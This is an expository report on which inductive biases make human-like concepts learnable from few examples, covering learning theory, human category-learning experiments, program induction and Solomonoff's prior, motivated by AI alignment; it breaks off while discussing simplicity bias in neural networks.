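# Which inductive biases make human-like concepts efficiently learnable, and why it matters for alignment

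## What it means for a concept to be efficiently learnable

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, treats a concept as a rule that separates the things it covers from those it doesn't, such as dogs from other animals. Formally, the rule is a function on inputs. (Some other theories model a concept as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that helps explain the observations, and so give the learner a different task.) Children learn such rules from a modest number of labelled examples, but those examples also fit an enormous number of other rules, most of which no person would consider. To generalise, a learner must therefore prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias.

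This report asks which inductive biases make human concepts learnable from few examples and with a feasible amount of computing. The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people want to specify goals in human concepts. The introductory site AISafety.info also warns that a system can fit its training data well and still go wrong in situations far from that data if its biases don't favor human values.

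### Why every learner needs a bias

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show how little data alone can determine which hypothesis to accept. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some date t and found them all green. These observations support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore also grue, so the same observations equally support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But the two hypotheses make incompatible predictions about an emerald first examined after t, which is grue only if it is blue.

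Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's solution was to prefer the word that is better entrenched, which is "green" because people have used it in far more past predictions than "grue". That seems right as a description of human practice, but it gives a newly built learner, with no history of using either word, no reason to prefer "green" as people do.

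The no-free-lunch theorems reach a similar conclusion by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four of the 256 possibilities remain, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one possibility, both wrong under another, and one right under each of the other two. Its average error across the four is one half, no better than tossing a coin, whether it extends the pattern it has seen or predicts the opposite.

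The averaging relies on a strong assumption, though, that all the possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, the six tasted kinds contain no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming at the outset that learning is impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version without this assumption. For any learner given fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is some task on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's rule is wrong at least 1/8 of the time. The proof relies on the fact that, for any input the learner has not seen, the possible labellings can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce identical data, so the learner makes the same guess for both and is wrong for one of them. Another learner that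 considered only the right labelling would make no mistakes on the same task.

Every learner needs a bias and every bias fails somewhere, but this doesn't mean each subject needs its own. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) found that the labels in real datasets compress far better than random labels, and that networks designed for images generalise on tables of airline delays. These results suggest that one broad preference for hypotheses with short programs could serve across many subjects.

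### Probably approximately correct learning

If a learner must have a bias, we need a way to measure how much a given bias helps it learn. The standard one is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the work that grew out of it.

The learner receives inputs drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D, each labeled yes or no by a target concept f. The learner doesn't know f, only that it belongs to a class of concepts fixed in advance. It outputs a hypothesis h from its hypothesis class H, the set of functions it can output. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input from D. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every D, every f in the class and every ε and δ between 0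 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with error at most ε. The definition allows some error, ε, because a sample may not contain rare inputs, and some probability of failure, δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs for a given ε and δ, and computational complexity is its running time. Theorists call learning efficient when the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/δ. The hypothesis must also be quick to apply. Otherwise, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, a learner could meet the time limit by just storing the sample and leaving all the computation until it has to make a prediction.

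The simplest bias to analyse is a finite list of candidates. Suppose H is finite and contains f, and the learner returns any member of H that agrees with all m examples. The number of examples it needs follows in four steps:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with f on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad hypothesis agrees with f on all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
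3. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them survives the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Setting that to be at most δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so at ε = 0.05, doubling the candidates adds only about 14 examples. Servedio makes the same point by saying that the number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the description that picks out one concept from the class.

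### Twenty yes/no features

Twenty yes/no features, such as whether an animal has feathers, has a beak or lives in water, give 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible descriptions of an animal. With ε = δ = 0.05, the learner should be at least 95% accurate at least 95% of the time.

One natural class consists of conjunctions, rules that require some features to be present, require others to be absent and ignore the rest. Each of the 20 features has three options, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is 25/0.05, or 500 examples, which is less than 0.05% of the possible descriptions.

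The learner also doesn't have to go through all 3.5 billion candidates. It can start with an impossible rule that requires every feature to be both present and absent, which makes 40 requirements, and remove those that each positive example violates. The first positive example removes 20. After 500 examples, the learner has made at most 20,000 checks, and the remaining rule fits the whole sample if any conjunction does.

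Without the bias, H contains every function of the 20 features. There are 2^1,048,576 of these, and the bound comes to about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible inputs. That many examples would be enough, but the bound doesn't show that a learner needs them all. The no-free-lunch theorem gives a lower limit. For any learner with fewer than 524,288 examples, there is some target on which it has at least a one in seven chance of being wrong 12.5% of the time or more. Both the chance of failure and the error rate are well above the 5% allowed for each.

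Counting hypotheses is a crude measure because it can't usefully compare infinite classes. A better measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "everything below a" on a number line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't accept the right of two points while rejecting the left. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval includes the outer two of three points and excludes the middle one. Upright rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to d/ε. The number of adjustable parameters is an unreliable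 guide to d. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine-based functions with a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For the conjunctions over 20 features, d is at most 31, while for the class of all functions it is 1,048,576, because that class shatters the entire set of inputs.

The figure of 500 holds only if the target is a conjunction. Suppose it is instead "has exactly one of these two features". If all descriptions are equally likely, the best conjunction still gets a quarter of them wrong, and more data can't help. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the approximation error. Enlarging the class reduces it, but raises the risk of picking a poor hypothesis from a limited sample. A learner can instead try only to come within ε of the best conjunction's error, however high that is. The bound for this goal has ε² where the earlier one had ε, and gives about 20,500 examples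 instead of 500. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that the theory can justify a learner relative to the hypothesis class it uses, but offers no absolute justification for any class.

### Data, computation and agreement

Conjunctions are an easy case, so they obscure the differences between several questions about learnability: whether there is enough data, whether a computer can find a good hypothesis in feasible time, and whether two learners would end up with the same concept.

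A small change to the class can make learning computationally hard even when there is enough data. Suppose a rule can join three conjunctions with "or", so that an animal qualifies if it satisfies any of them. With 20 features there are at most 3^60 such rules, and fewer than 1,400 examples are enough. But no algorithm can learn these rules in time polynomial in the number of features and express its answer in the same form, unless every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) has a fast randomised algorithm. The learner can avoid this difficulty by writing its answer in a different form. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each met when at least one of up to three conditions holds, and the striking-out procedure works on that list as before. This requires more data, because 20 features yield 9,920 distinct requirements, which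 raises the bound to about 138,000 examples.

The gap between the data and the computation needed for learning can be much wider. Servedio observes that a polynomial number of examples is enough even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because each circuit has a fairly short description, but finding a circuit that fits the examples is hard. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2024) discusses classes that no algorithm can learn, however long it runs, even though enough data exist. These classes are probably a curiosity, since the known examples depend on arbitrary choices, such as how one numbers the proofs of arithmetic, and Akbari and Harrison-Trainor prove that natural classes don't have this problem under mild assumptions.

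Whether a concept counts as efficiently learnable depends on the language used to describe it, so a claim of efficient learnability means little unless it specifies that language. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) notes that if functions are described by their full truth tables, every Boolean function counts as efficiently learnable, because the running time may then grow with the size of the table. For 20 features, the table has over a million rows.

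The PAC guarantee provides only a weak form of agreement between learners. Two hypotheses that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on 10%, which is more than 100,000 of the animal descriptions if all are equally likely. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the examples. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

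Suppose two learners are learning to identify birds in a place where everything with a beak has feathers and everything with feathers has a beak. One learns the rule "has feathers" and the other learns "has a beak". Both rules have zero error, and more examples from the same place can't distinguish between them. A turtle would, because it has a beak but no feathers. Similarly, if every emerald in the distribution comes from before t, "green" and "grue" both have zero error. Which one a learner adopts depends on its bias, including any preference between hypotheses in the same class that fit the data equally well.

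Two learners can also compute the same function in different ways. One might store a rule as three alternatives and the other as a list of thousands of requirements, yet they would classify every possible animal the same way. They share a concept if a concept is a function on inputs, but they may not if it is a latent variable in the learner's own model. The PAC definition does not address this distinction.

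## Which concepts people find easy to learn

When many concepts fit the same examples, a learner's bias determines which one it adopts. We can therefore study the human bias by seeing which concepts people learn quickly. Psychologists often use invented categories for this, because nobody has seen them before and the experimenter can change the rule that defines a category while keeping the objects the same.

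### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1961. Their objects had three features with two values each, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). That makes eight objects, of which four belonged to the category. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of these differ only in which feature plays which role, and just six types remain:

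- Type I depends on one feature. An example is all the squares.
- Type II depends on two features, as in black squares and white triangles.
- Types III, IV and V follow one feature with exceptions. A type V category might contain the squares, except that the small white square has changed places with the small white triangle.
- Type VI depends equally on all three. An object might belong if it has an even number of the features "square", "black" and "large".

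People made the fewest errors on type I, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. But Shepard and his coauthors had tested only six people. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students, who each learned two of the six types. A computer showed one object at a time, the student chose a category, and the computer gave the right answer. Learning ended after 32 trials in a row without an error, or after 400 trials in total. The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961.

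Type II is surprisingly easy to learn. If people simply expected similar objects to belong together, they should find it harder than types III and IV, because changing one feature switches an object's category two times out of three in type II but only half the time in types III and IV. Shepard and his coauthors suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant third feature. Nosofsky and colleagues found support for this when they fitted four models to their data. The best fit came from ALCOVE, which compares new objects with remembered examples and learns how much attention to give each feature.

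### Short formulas

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed a simpler explanation, that a concept is hard to learn to the extent that its shortest logical description is long. Let a mean "square", b "black" and c "large". A prime means "not", letters side by side mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". The length of a formula is the number of letters in it, counting repeats. Listing four objects in full takes 12 letters, and the types differ in how far this list shrinks:

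- Type I: abc + abc′ + ab′c + ab′c′. Every term contains a, and the rest covers every combination of b and c, so the formula shrinks to a, which has length 1.
- Type II: abc + abc′ + a′b′c + a′b′c′. Here c makes no difference, which leaves ab + a′b′, with length 4.
- Type VI: abc′ + ab′c + a′bc + a′b′c′. No two of these objects differ in just one feature, so no feature drops out of any term. We can only collect the terms with a and those with a′, giving a(bc′ + b′c) + a′(bc + b′c′), with length 10.

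Feldman gave types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, so the lengths matched the order of difficulty. He then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features. The 215 participants studied pictures of invented amoebas, separated into members and non-members of a "species", and then classified each amoeba from memory. They were less accurate when the formulas were longer. Formula length and whether the category was the smaller or larger of the two groups together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. The size of the category may also explain why people learn "a and b" more easily than "a or b". The two formulas are equally long, but "and" picks out one combination of the two features while "or" picks out three.

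However, some of Feldman's formulas weren't the shortest possible. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) used a more systematic method and found that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of the six types. Type III, for example, shortens to a′c′ + b′c, which has length 4.

| Type | Length according to Feldman | Shortest length | Average trials to learn (Nosofsky and colleagues) |
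|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 122 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 127 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 134 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | over 190 |

Types II and III now tie, although students needed over 40% more trials to learn type III than type II. Vigo (2009) reports in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* that nine of Feldman's 41 values are too high.

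A more basic problem is that the length of a formula depends on the language it is written in. If we add a symbol for "exactly one of", type VI needs only three letters and comes out simpler than type III, but people find it the hardest of all. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty. Formula length predicts human learning only if we have chosen the connectives and features that people use, and in these experiments the experimenter chose the features. A good fit might therefore reflect how Feldman drew the amoebas more than how people think. When the objects are patches of colour that vary in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately, type II loses its advantage even though its logical form is the same.

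Other theories predict the order without formulas. ALCOVE uses remembered examples and attention, and Vigo measures how much of a category stays the same when one of its features is switched. The experiments do support the claim that people learn regular categories faster than irregular ones, given features they can easily tell apart. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far Feldman's result would extend beyond such concepts, which is a fair question because everyday concepts like "dog" don't come with a short list of yes/no features.

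### Learning from a few positive examples

Feldman's participants saw every member and non-member of a category, but a child learning a word may get only a few examples of what it covers. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied this with a guessing game. Some of the numbers from 1 to 100 fit a hidden rule. The player sees one or more numbers chosen at random from those that fit, and judges how likely other numbers are to fit too.

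Eight people played. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with 8 and 17 a little higher than 9 and 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else, although "even numbers" also fits those four examples. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to these and were more doubtful about numbers further away.

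Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. If a hypothesis h covers |h| numbers and the examples are drawn at random from those numbers, then n examples have likelihood 1/|h|ⁿ, or zero if any example falls outside h. Smaller hypotheses that contain all the examples therefore have higher likelihoods, and this advantage, called the size principle, grows exponentially with the number of examples.

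Suppose a player considers three rules and initially finds them equally plausible: powers of two (six numbers, from 2 to 64), numbers from 10 to 20 (eleven) and even numbers (fifty). After the example 16, the likelihoods are 1/6, 1/11 and 1/50. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%. The player should then expect the rule to accept 32 with probability 67%, since 32 is both a power of two and even, and 18 with probability 40%. Three more examples, 8, 2 and 64, rule out the range from 10 to 20 and change the other two likelihoods to 1/6⁴ and 1/50⁴. After these four examples, the player should be almost certain that the rule is powers of two, which is now about 4,800 times as probable as even numbers. The probability that the rule accepts 18 has dropped to 0.02%.

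By comparison, the PAC bound from the previous section requires about 230 examples to choose among the 5,083 hypotheses in Tenenbaum's full model, at ε = δ = 0.05. That bound has to hold for every rule on the list and every distribution of examples. People can learn the rule from four examples when it is much smaller than its rivals and the examples are drawn at random from the category. If someone instead picked numbers without regard to the rule and then labelled them, the smaller hypotheses would have no such advantage.

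The size principle isn't enough on its own, though. The set containing just 2, 8, 16 and 64 is smaller than the set of powers of two, so its likelihood is five times as high. A learner rejects it only because its prior is low, and in Tenenbaum's model the prior is zero. The model includes only familiar mathematical properties and ranges of consecutive numbers, which Tenenbaum chose based on people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. It matches the players' ratings closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit drops to 0.74 without the size principle, and to 0.47 for a learner that always picks the smallest fitting hypothesis. So the model explains well how people choose among hypotheses, but Tenenbaum supplied the hypotheses, and they contain much of the human bias.

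### Concepts as programs

Researchers can supply fewer hypotheses by hand if they give the learner basic parts and a way to combine them. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) did this for logical rules, with a prior that makes longer rules less probable. Using programs instead of logical rules extends this approach to concepts that no simple formula captures.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that learns a new handwritten character from one example. The system represents a character as a small program that combines pen movements into strokes and strokes into a whole. It first learns from 30 alphabets which movements and arrangements are common. Then it sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet, looks for programs that could have drawn it, and picks out another drawing of the same character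 from 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best deep network in the comparison. The concept is a latent variable, the program behind the drawing, so the system can also use it to produce new examples. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the system had learned from recordings of pen strokes and its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes.

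Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, started with much less. Their learner has general operations such as joining two strings, testing whether they are equal, flipping a coin and letting a program call itself. It considers every program that these operations can form, and its prior penalises complexity, much like Solomonoff's prior over all computer programs. They tested it on 74 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a pattern. In one, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, a simplified version of the way each "if" in a sentence needs a "then". The learner found a program that puts an a at the front and a b at the end, and flips a coin to decide whether to repeat this in the middle.

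Yang and Piantadosi's learner, which prefers short programs, usually needed few examples to learn a language, often fewer than ten. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, it was nearly perfect after about 10 examples, while a learner that just memorised strings would need around 100,000. It also learned the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on more easily than the finite one that stops at aaa, because the infinite one has a shorter program. This undermines the argument that children must be born with tight restrictions on grammar because they could never learn an infinite language from examples. The learner did poorly on the language of all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is easy to describe in English but awkward to express with the operations its programs use. Yang and Piantadosi don't expect it to match people closely without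 further assumptions about memory and perception. Their results show that a general preference for short programs can be enough to learn such patterns, but not that people learn them this way.

### Patterns in the world's languages

Languages offer evidence that doesn't depend on stimuli chosen by an experimenter. If some concepts are easier to learn, they should be more likely to survive as languages are passed on to children, and so appear in many languages.

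The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it. If red is convex, for example, any shade between two shades of red is also red. Gerhard Jäger (2010) found that colour terms are close to convex in the World Color Survey, which covers 110 languages. "Grue" is not convex, because it switches from green to blue at time t. But convexity answers Goodman only if we have independent reasons for choosing the dimensions, such as people's judgments of similarity.

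Convexity alone doesn't make a concept learnable from few examples. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with any selection of them as its corners contains those points and leaves out the rest. Convex regions in a plane therefore shatter sets of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite. In Gärdenfors's stronger proposal, each concept has a typical example, or prototype, and covers whatever is closer to that prototype than to any other. With two prototypes in a plane, the boundary is a straight line, and the VC dimension is 3.

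*Learnability and semantic universals* (2019), by Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik, tests whether the kinds of meaning that quantity words share across languages are easier to learn. Simple quantity words tend to be monotone. If "at least four dogs are barking" is true, it stays true when another dog starts to bark. No known language has a simple word meaning "at least six or at most two", which can go from true to false and back again as more dogs bark. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to judge whether such statements were true. The networks learned monotone meanings faster than non-monotone ones, and meanings that depend only on numbers ("at least three") faster than those that depend on order ("the first three"). A third shared property is that the truth of a statement depends only on the things named by the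 noun, so to check "every dog barks" we need only look at dogs. The networks learned meanings without this property just as easily. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik later found that networks also learn colour terms more easily when they are convex, meaning that a term covers every shade between any two shades it covers. Since nobody had adjusted the networks to match human languages, these results are evidence that languages favour some meanings because they are easier to learn. The evidence is indirect, because what is easy for a network may not be easy for a child.

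Sound patterns suggest a much narrower bias than the one in Yang and Piantadosi's learner. English has no words that begin with "bn", so "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" couldn't. A learner can acquire restrictions like this by recording every pair of neighbouring sounds it hears and rejecting words that contain any other pair. With 40 sounds and a marker for the edge of a word, there are at most 1,681 pairs to record. Some languages, such as Navajo, restrict which s-like sounds can occur in the same word even when they are far apart. A learner can acquire these restrictions by recording which sounds come before which others, at any distance. *Typology emerges from simplicity in representations and learning* (Dakotah Lambert, Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, 2021) derives several such classes of patterns from the requirement that learning take little time and memory. Linguists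 call these classes subregular because they are simpler than the regular languages, which are all the patterns a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

The rule "a word must have an even number of s-sounds" is regular but outside the simplest classes, and no known language has it. It is the same kind of rule as type VI, the category people found hardest. Regine Lai (2015) tested the idea more directly by teaching adults invented words. The adults learned a pattern in which all the s-like sounds in a word had to match, but not one in which only the first and last had to match. Both patterns are regular, but only the first occurs in known languages.

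### Giving human biases to networks

If a bias like this helps people learn, we might try to build it into a neural network. One approach is to train the network on human descriptions, as Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) did in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They first found out what people expect to see on a 4 × 4 grid of red and white tiles. They covered one tile, asked someone to guess its colour assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid, and passed the result to the next person with another tile covered. After many rounds, the grids that people find most natural appear most often. They then trained a network to predict covered tiles on these grids and used it to produce a control set with similar statistics.

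People and networks played a game in which they had to uncover all the red tiles on a grid while hitting as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the control grids. A network trained on human grids did better on the control grids, although it had never seen any. It had apparently learned the statistics of the human grids without the concepts behind them. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks to play the game while also predicting a numerical encoding of each grid's description. When the descriptions were written by people, who used ideas such as lines and letters, the network did better on the human grids, as people do. Descriptions that only listed the position of each red tile also improved the network's play, but it still did better on the control grids. Since both kinds of description went through the same encoder, the difference must come from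 their content.

Programs for drawing the grids had a similar effect, but only when the system that wrote them could save and reuse useful pieces. Otherwise, the network's scores on the two sets of grids did not differ significantly. So abstraction, in words or in code, made the networks more human-like. These experiments all used grids of sixteen tiles, and the researchers had to design the drawing language themselves.

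Another approach is meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used it to teach networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, as a child who knows "skip" and "jump twice" understands "skip twice". In each problem, the network saw a few instructions in an invented language and had to carry out new combinations of them. The words changed meaning from one problem to the next, so memorising them didn't help. On a test of this kind, people answered correctly about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made some of the same typical mistakes. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, attribute such results to practice, because ordinary training never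 rewards a network for this skill. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, emphasise that these models get their biases from experience, though in this case the researchers designed the experience to teach the bias.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted to give a neural network a prior much like Yang and Piantadosi's. They sampled formal languages from that prior, trained a copy of a recurrent network on each one, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that later copies would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, the network could learn new formal languages from few examples. It could also learn from millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian learner.

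Researchers disagree about whether the network has acquired the prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) argues that the method only finds starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks in relatively few steps. The distinction matters because a prior also determines what a learner concludes from ambiguous data, while a good starting point guarantees only fast learning on tasks like those in training. To settle this, we would have to compare the network with the Bayesian learner on examples that fit several languages. Any bias the network has must lie in its starting weights, since it is otherwise the same as an ordinary network. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) looks for this bias there and reports a consistent geometry in the weights of meta-learned networks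 across different architectures and kinds of function.

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) extends the method by training a network first on data from a Bayesian model and then on records of human behaviour. The second stage lets the network pick up regularities that the designers of the Bayesian model missed, even when there is little human data. The network may therefore predict people's choices better, but the paper acknowledges that people don't acquire their own biases this way.

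## Short descriptions as an inductive bias

Yang and Piantadosi's learner needed few examples because it preferred short programs. A general theory of this preference covers every pattern a computer can produce. A learner with this preference needs data roughly in proportion to the length of the shortest description of what it is learning. But nobody can run the best-known learner of this kind, and, as with Feldman's formulas, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

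### Unequal weights

The bound for a finite list of hypotheses treated them all alike. A learner can instead favour some from the start by giving each hypothesis h a weight p(h), as long as the weights sum to at most 1. The list can then be infinite. The earlier argument needs only a small change:

1. As before, a hypothesis with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most e^(−εm).
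2. Give each hypothesis its own error threshold, (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m. Putting this in place of ε shows that a hypothesis with an error above its threshold survives with probability at most p(h) × δ.
3. The weights sum to at most 1, so the probability that any such hypothesis survives is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the data has an error no higher than its threshold. To bring the threshold of h down to ε, the learner needs m ≥ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples. If every weight p(h) is 1/|H|, this is the earlier bound.

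Description lengths are a natural source of weights. If each hypothesis has a description in bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another, the weights p(h) = 2^(−length) sum to at most 1, and ln(1/p(h)) is about 0.69 times the length. At ε = δ = 0.05, a rule with a 10-bit description needs about 200 examples and one with a 100-bit description about 1,450. Each extra bit adds about 14 examples, the same number as doubling the size of a finite list of hypotheses.

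The bound holds for any weights the learner fixes before seeing the data, so it doesn't require the world to be simple. A badly chosen code gives the true rule a long description, so the learner needs correspondingly more examples.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using a general-purpose programming language as the code. His learner predicts the next symbol of a sequence instead of labelling independent examples. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a computer running random bits as a program produces output that begins with that sequence. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so sequences with short programs get most of the probability. The concept is a latent variable, as it was for the system that learned handwritten characters.

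The guarantee for this learner has a short proof. Suppose a program of K bits prints the sequence.

1. The learner gives the whole sequence a prior probability of at least 2^(−K).
2. That probability is the product of the probabilities the learner gives to each correct symbol in turn. The product therefore never falls below 2^(−K), however long the sequence goes on.
3. If the learner always predicts the symbol it considers most likely, then whenever it is wrong, it gave the correct symbol a probability of at most one half. Each mistake at least halves the product.
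4. The learner therefore makes at most K mistakes.

A learner makes at most 100 mistakes on a pattern with a 100-bit program, even if the sequence never ends. The result extends to random sources, such as a biased coin, as long as a program can compute their probabilities. The learner's probabilities then converge to the true ones, and the total expected squared error is at most proportional to the length of that program. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists fast convergence and strong bounds among the prior's advantages. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions an argument that, among priors that a program can approximate from below, no other gives a better prediction bound.

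Like the PAC guarantee, these results concern only predictions, so two learners can both predict a sequence perfectly while relying on different programs.

### Two languages, two rankings

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much it can vary. If A and B are universal languages, meaning they can express every possible computation, then an object's complexity in A is at most its complexity in B plus a constant. The proof is that putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the object's shortest program in B gives a program in A that produces the same object. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object.

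For a file of a million bits, a 1,000-bit interpreter changes the complexity by at most 0.1% of the file's length. But everyday concepts may have descriptions much shorter than the interpreter, and then the interpreter's length can determine which concept is simpler.

Goodman's colour words provide an example. Suppose that language A describes "green" in 20 bits and "grue" in 60, since "grue" also needs a date and a second colour. In language B, the single bit 0 is a complete program that means "grue", and a 1 followed by any program from A runs that program. B is universal because it can run every program from A with one extra bit. In B, "grue" takes 1 bit and "green" takes 21. Under the prior based on A, "green" is 2^40, or about a trillion, times as probable as "grue", while under the prior based on B, "grue" is about a million times as probable as "green". This is consistent with the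 invariance theorem, because an interpreter for B written in A has to include the definition of "grue", so the constant is at least 59 bits.

The same trick can put any finite list of concepts in any order. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes this dependence on a language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the usual reply, that learners with different Solomonoff priors come to agree as they see more data. With the emeralds, they agree only after time t, because no earlier emerald changes the odds. The first green emerald examined after t refutes "grue", and by then the learner that uses B has made just one mistake about "grue". The bound applies only to the number of mistakes, not to when they happen or how serious they are.

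### Why nobody can run it

Computing the prior probability of a sequence requires knowing which programs eventually print it. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. One can approximate the probability by running all programs side by side and adding up the weights of those that have printed the sequence so far. The total approaches the true value, but there is no general way to know how close it is.

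Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the charge that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that this reply undermines their other defence, that different priors converge, because the approximations don't always converge with one another.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy attributes the difficulty of learning efficiently with Solomonoff's prior to the individual hypotheses. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy points out that efficient algorithms can learn from some exponentially large sets of hypotheses by exploiting their structure. But in Solomonoff's prior every program is a hypothesis, so running even one can require an arbitrarily large amount of computation.

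One way to make the prior computable is to count only programs that finish within a time limit, or to give slow programs less weight, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does. But there are still too many programs to try. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 80 trillion years to test them all. A faster method would have to avoid this search, and cryptographers have good reason to think that no fast method always can, because some short, fast programs appear to produce output that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Kosoy concludes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme updated in 2023, that such time limits typically give agents that are computable but still intractable.

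### Simple functions in neural networks

Neural networks are fast enough to use, and they seem to be biased toward simple functions, though nobody deliberately designed them to be. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis demonstrated this in 2018 with small networks that take seven yes/no inputs. When the weights were random, some functions came up repeatedly, and these were simple. Seven yes/no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If random weights produced all of them equally often, the same function would almost never come up twice.

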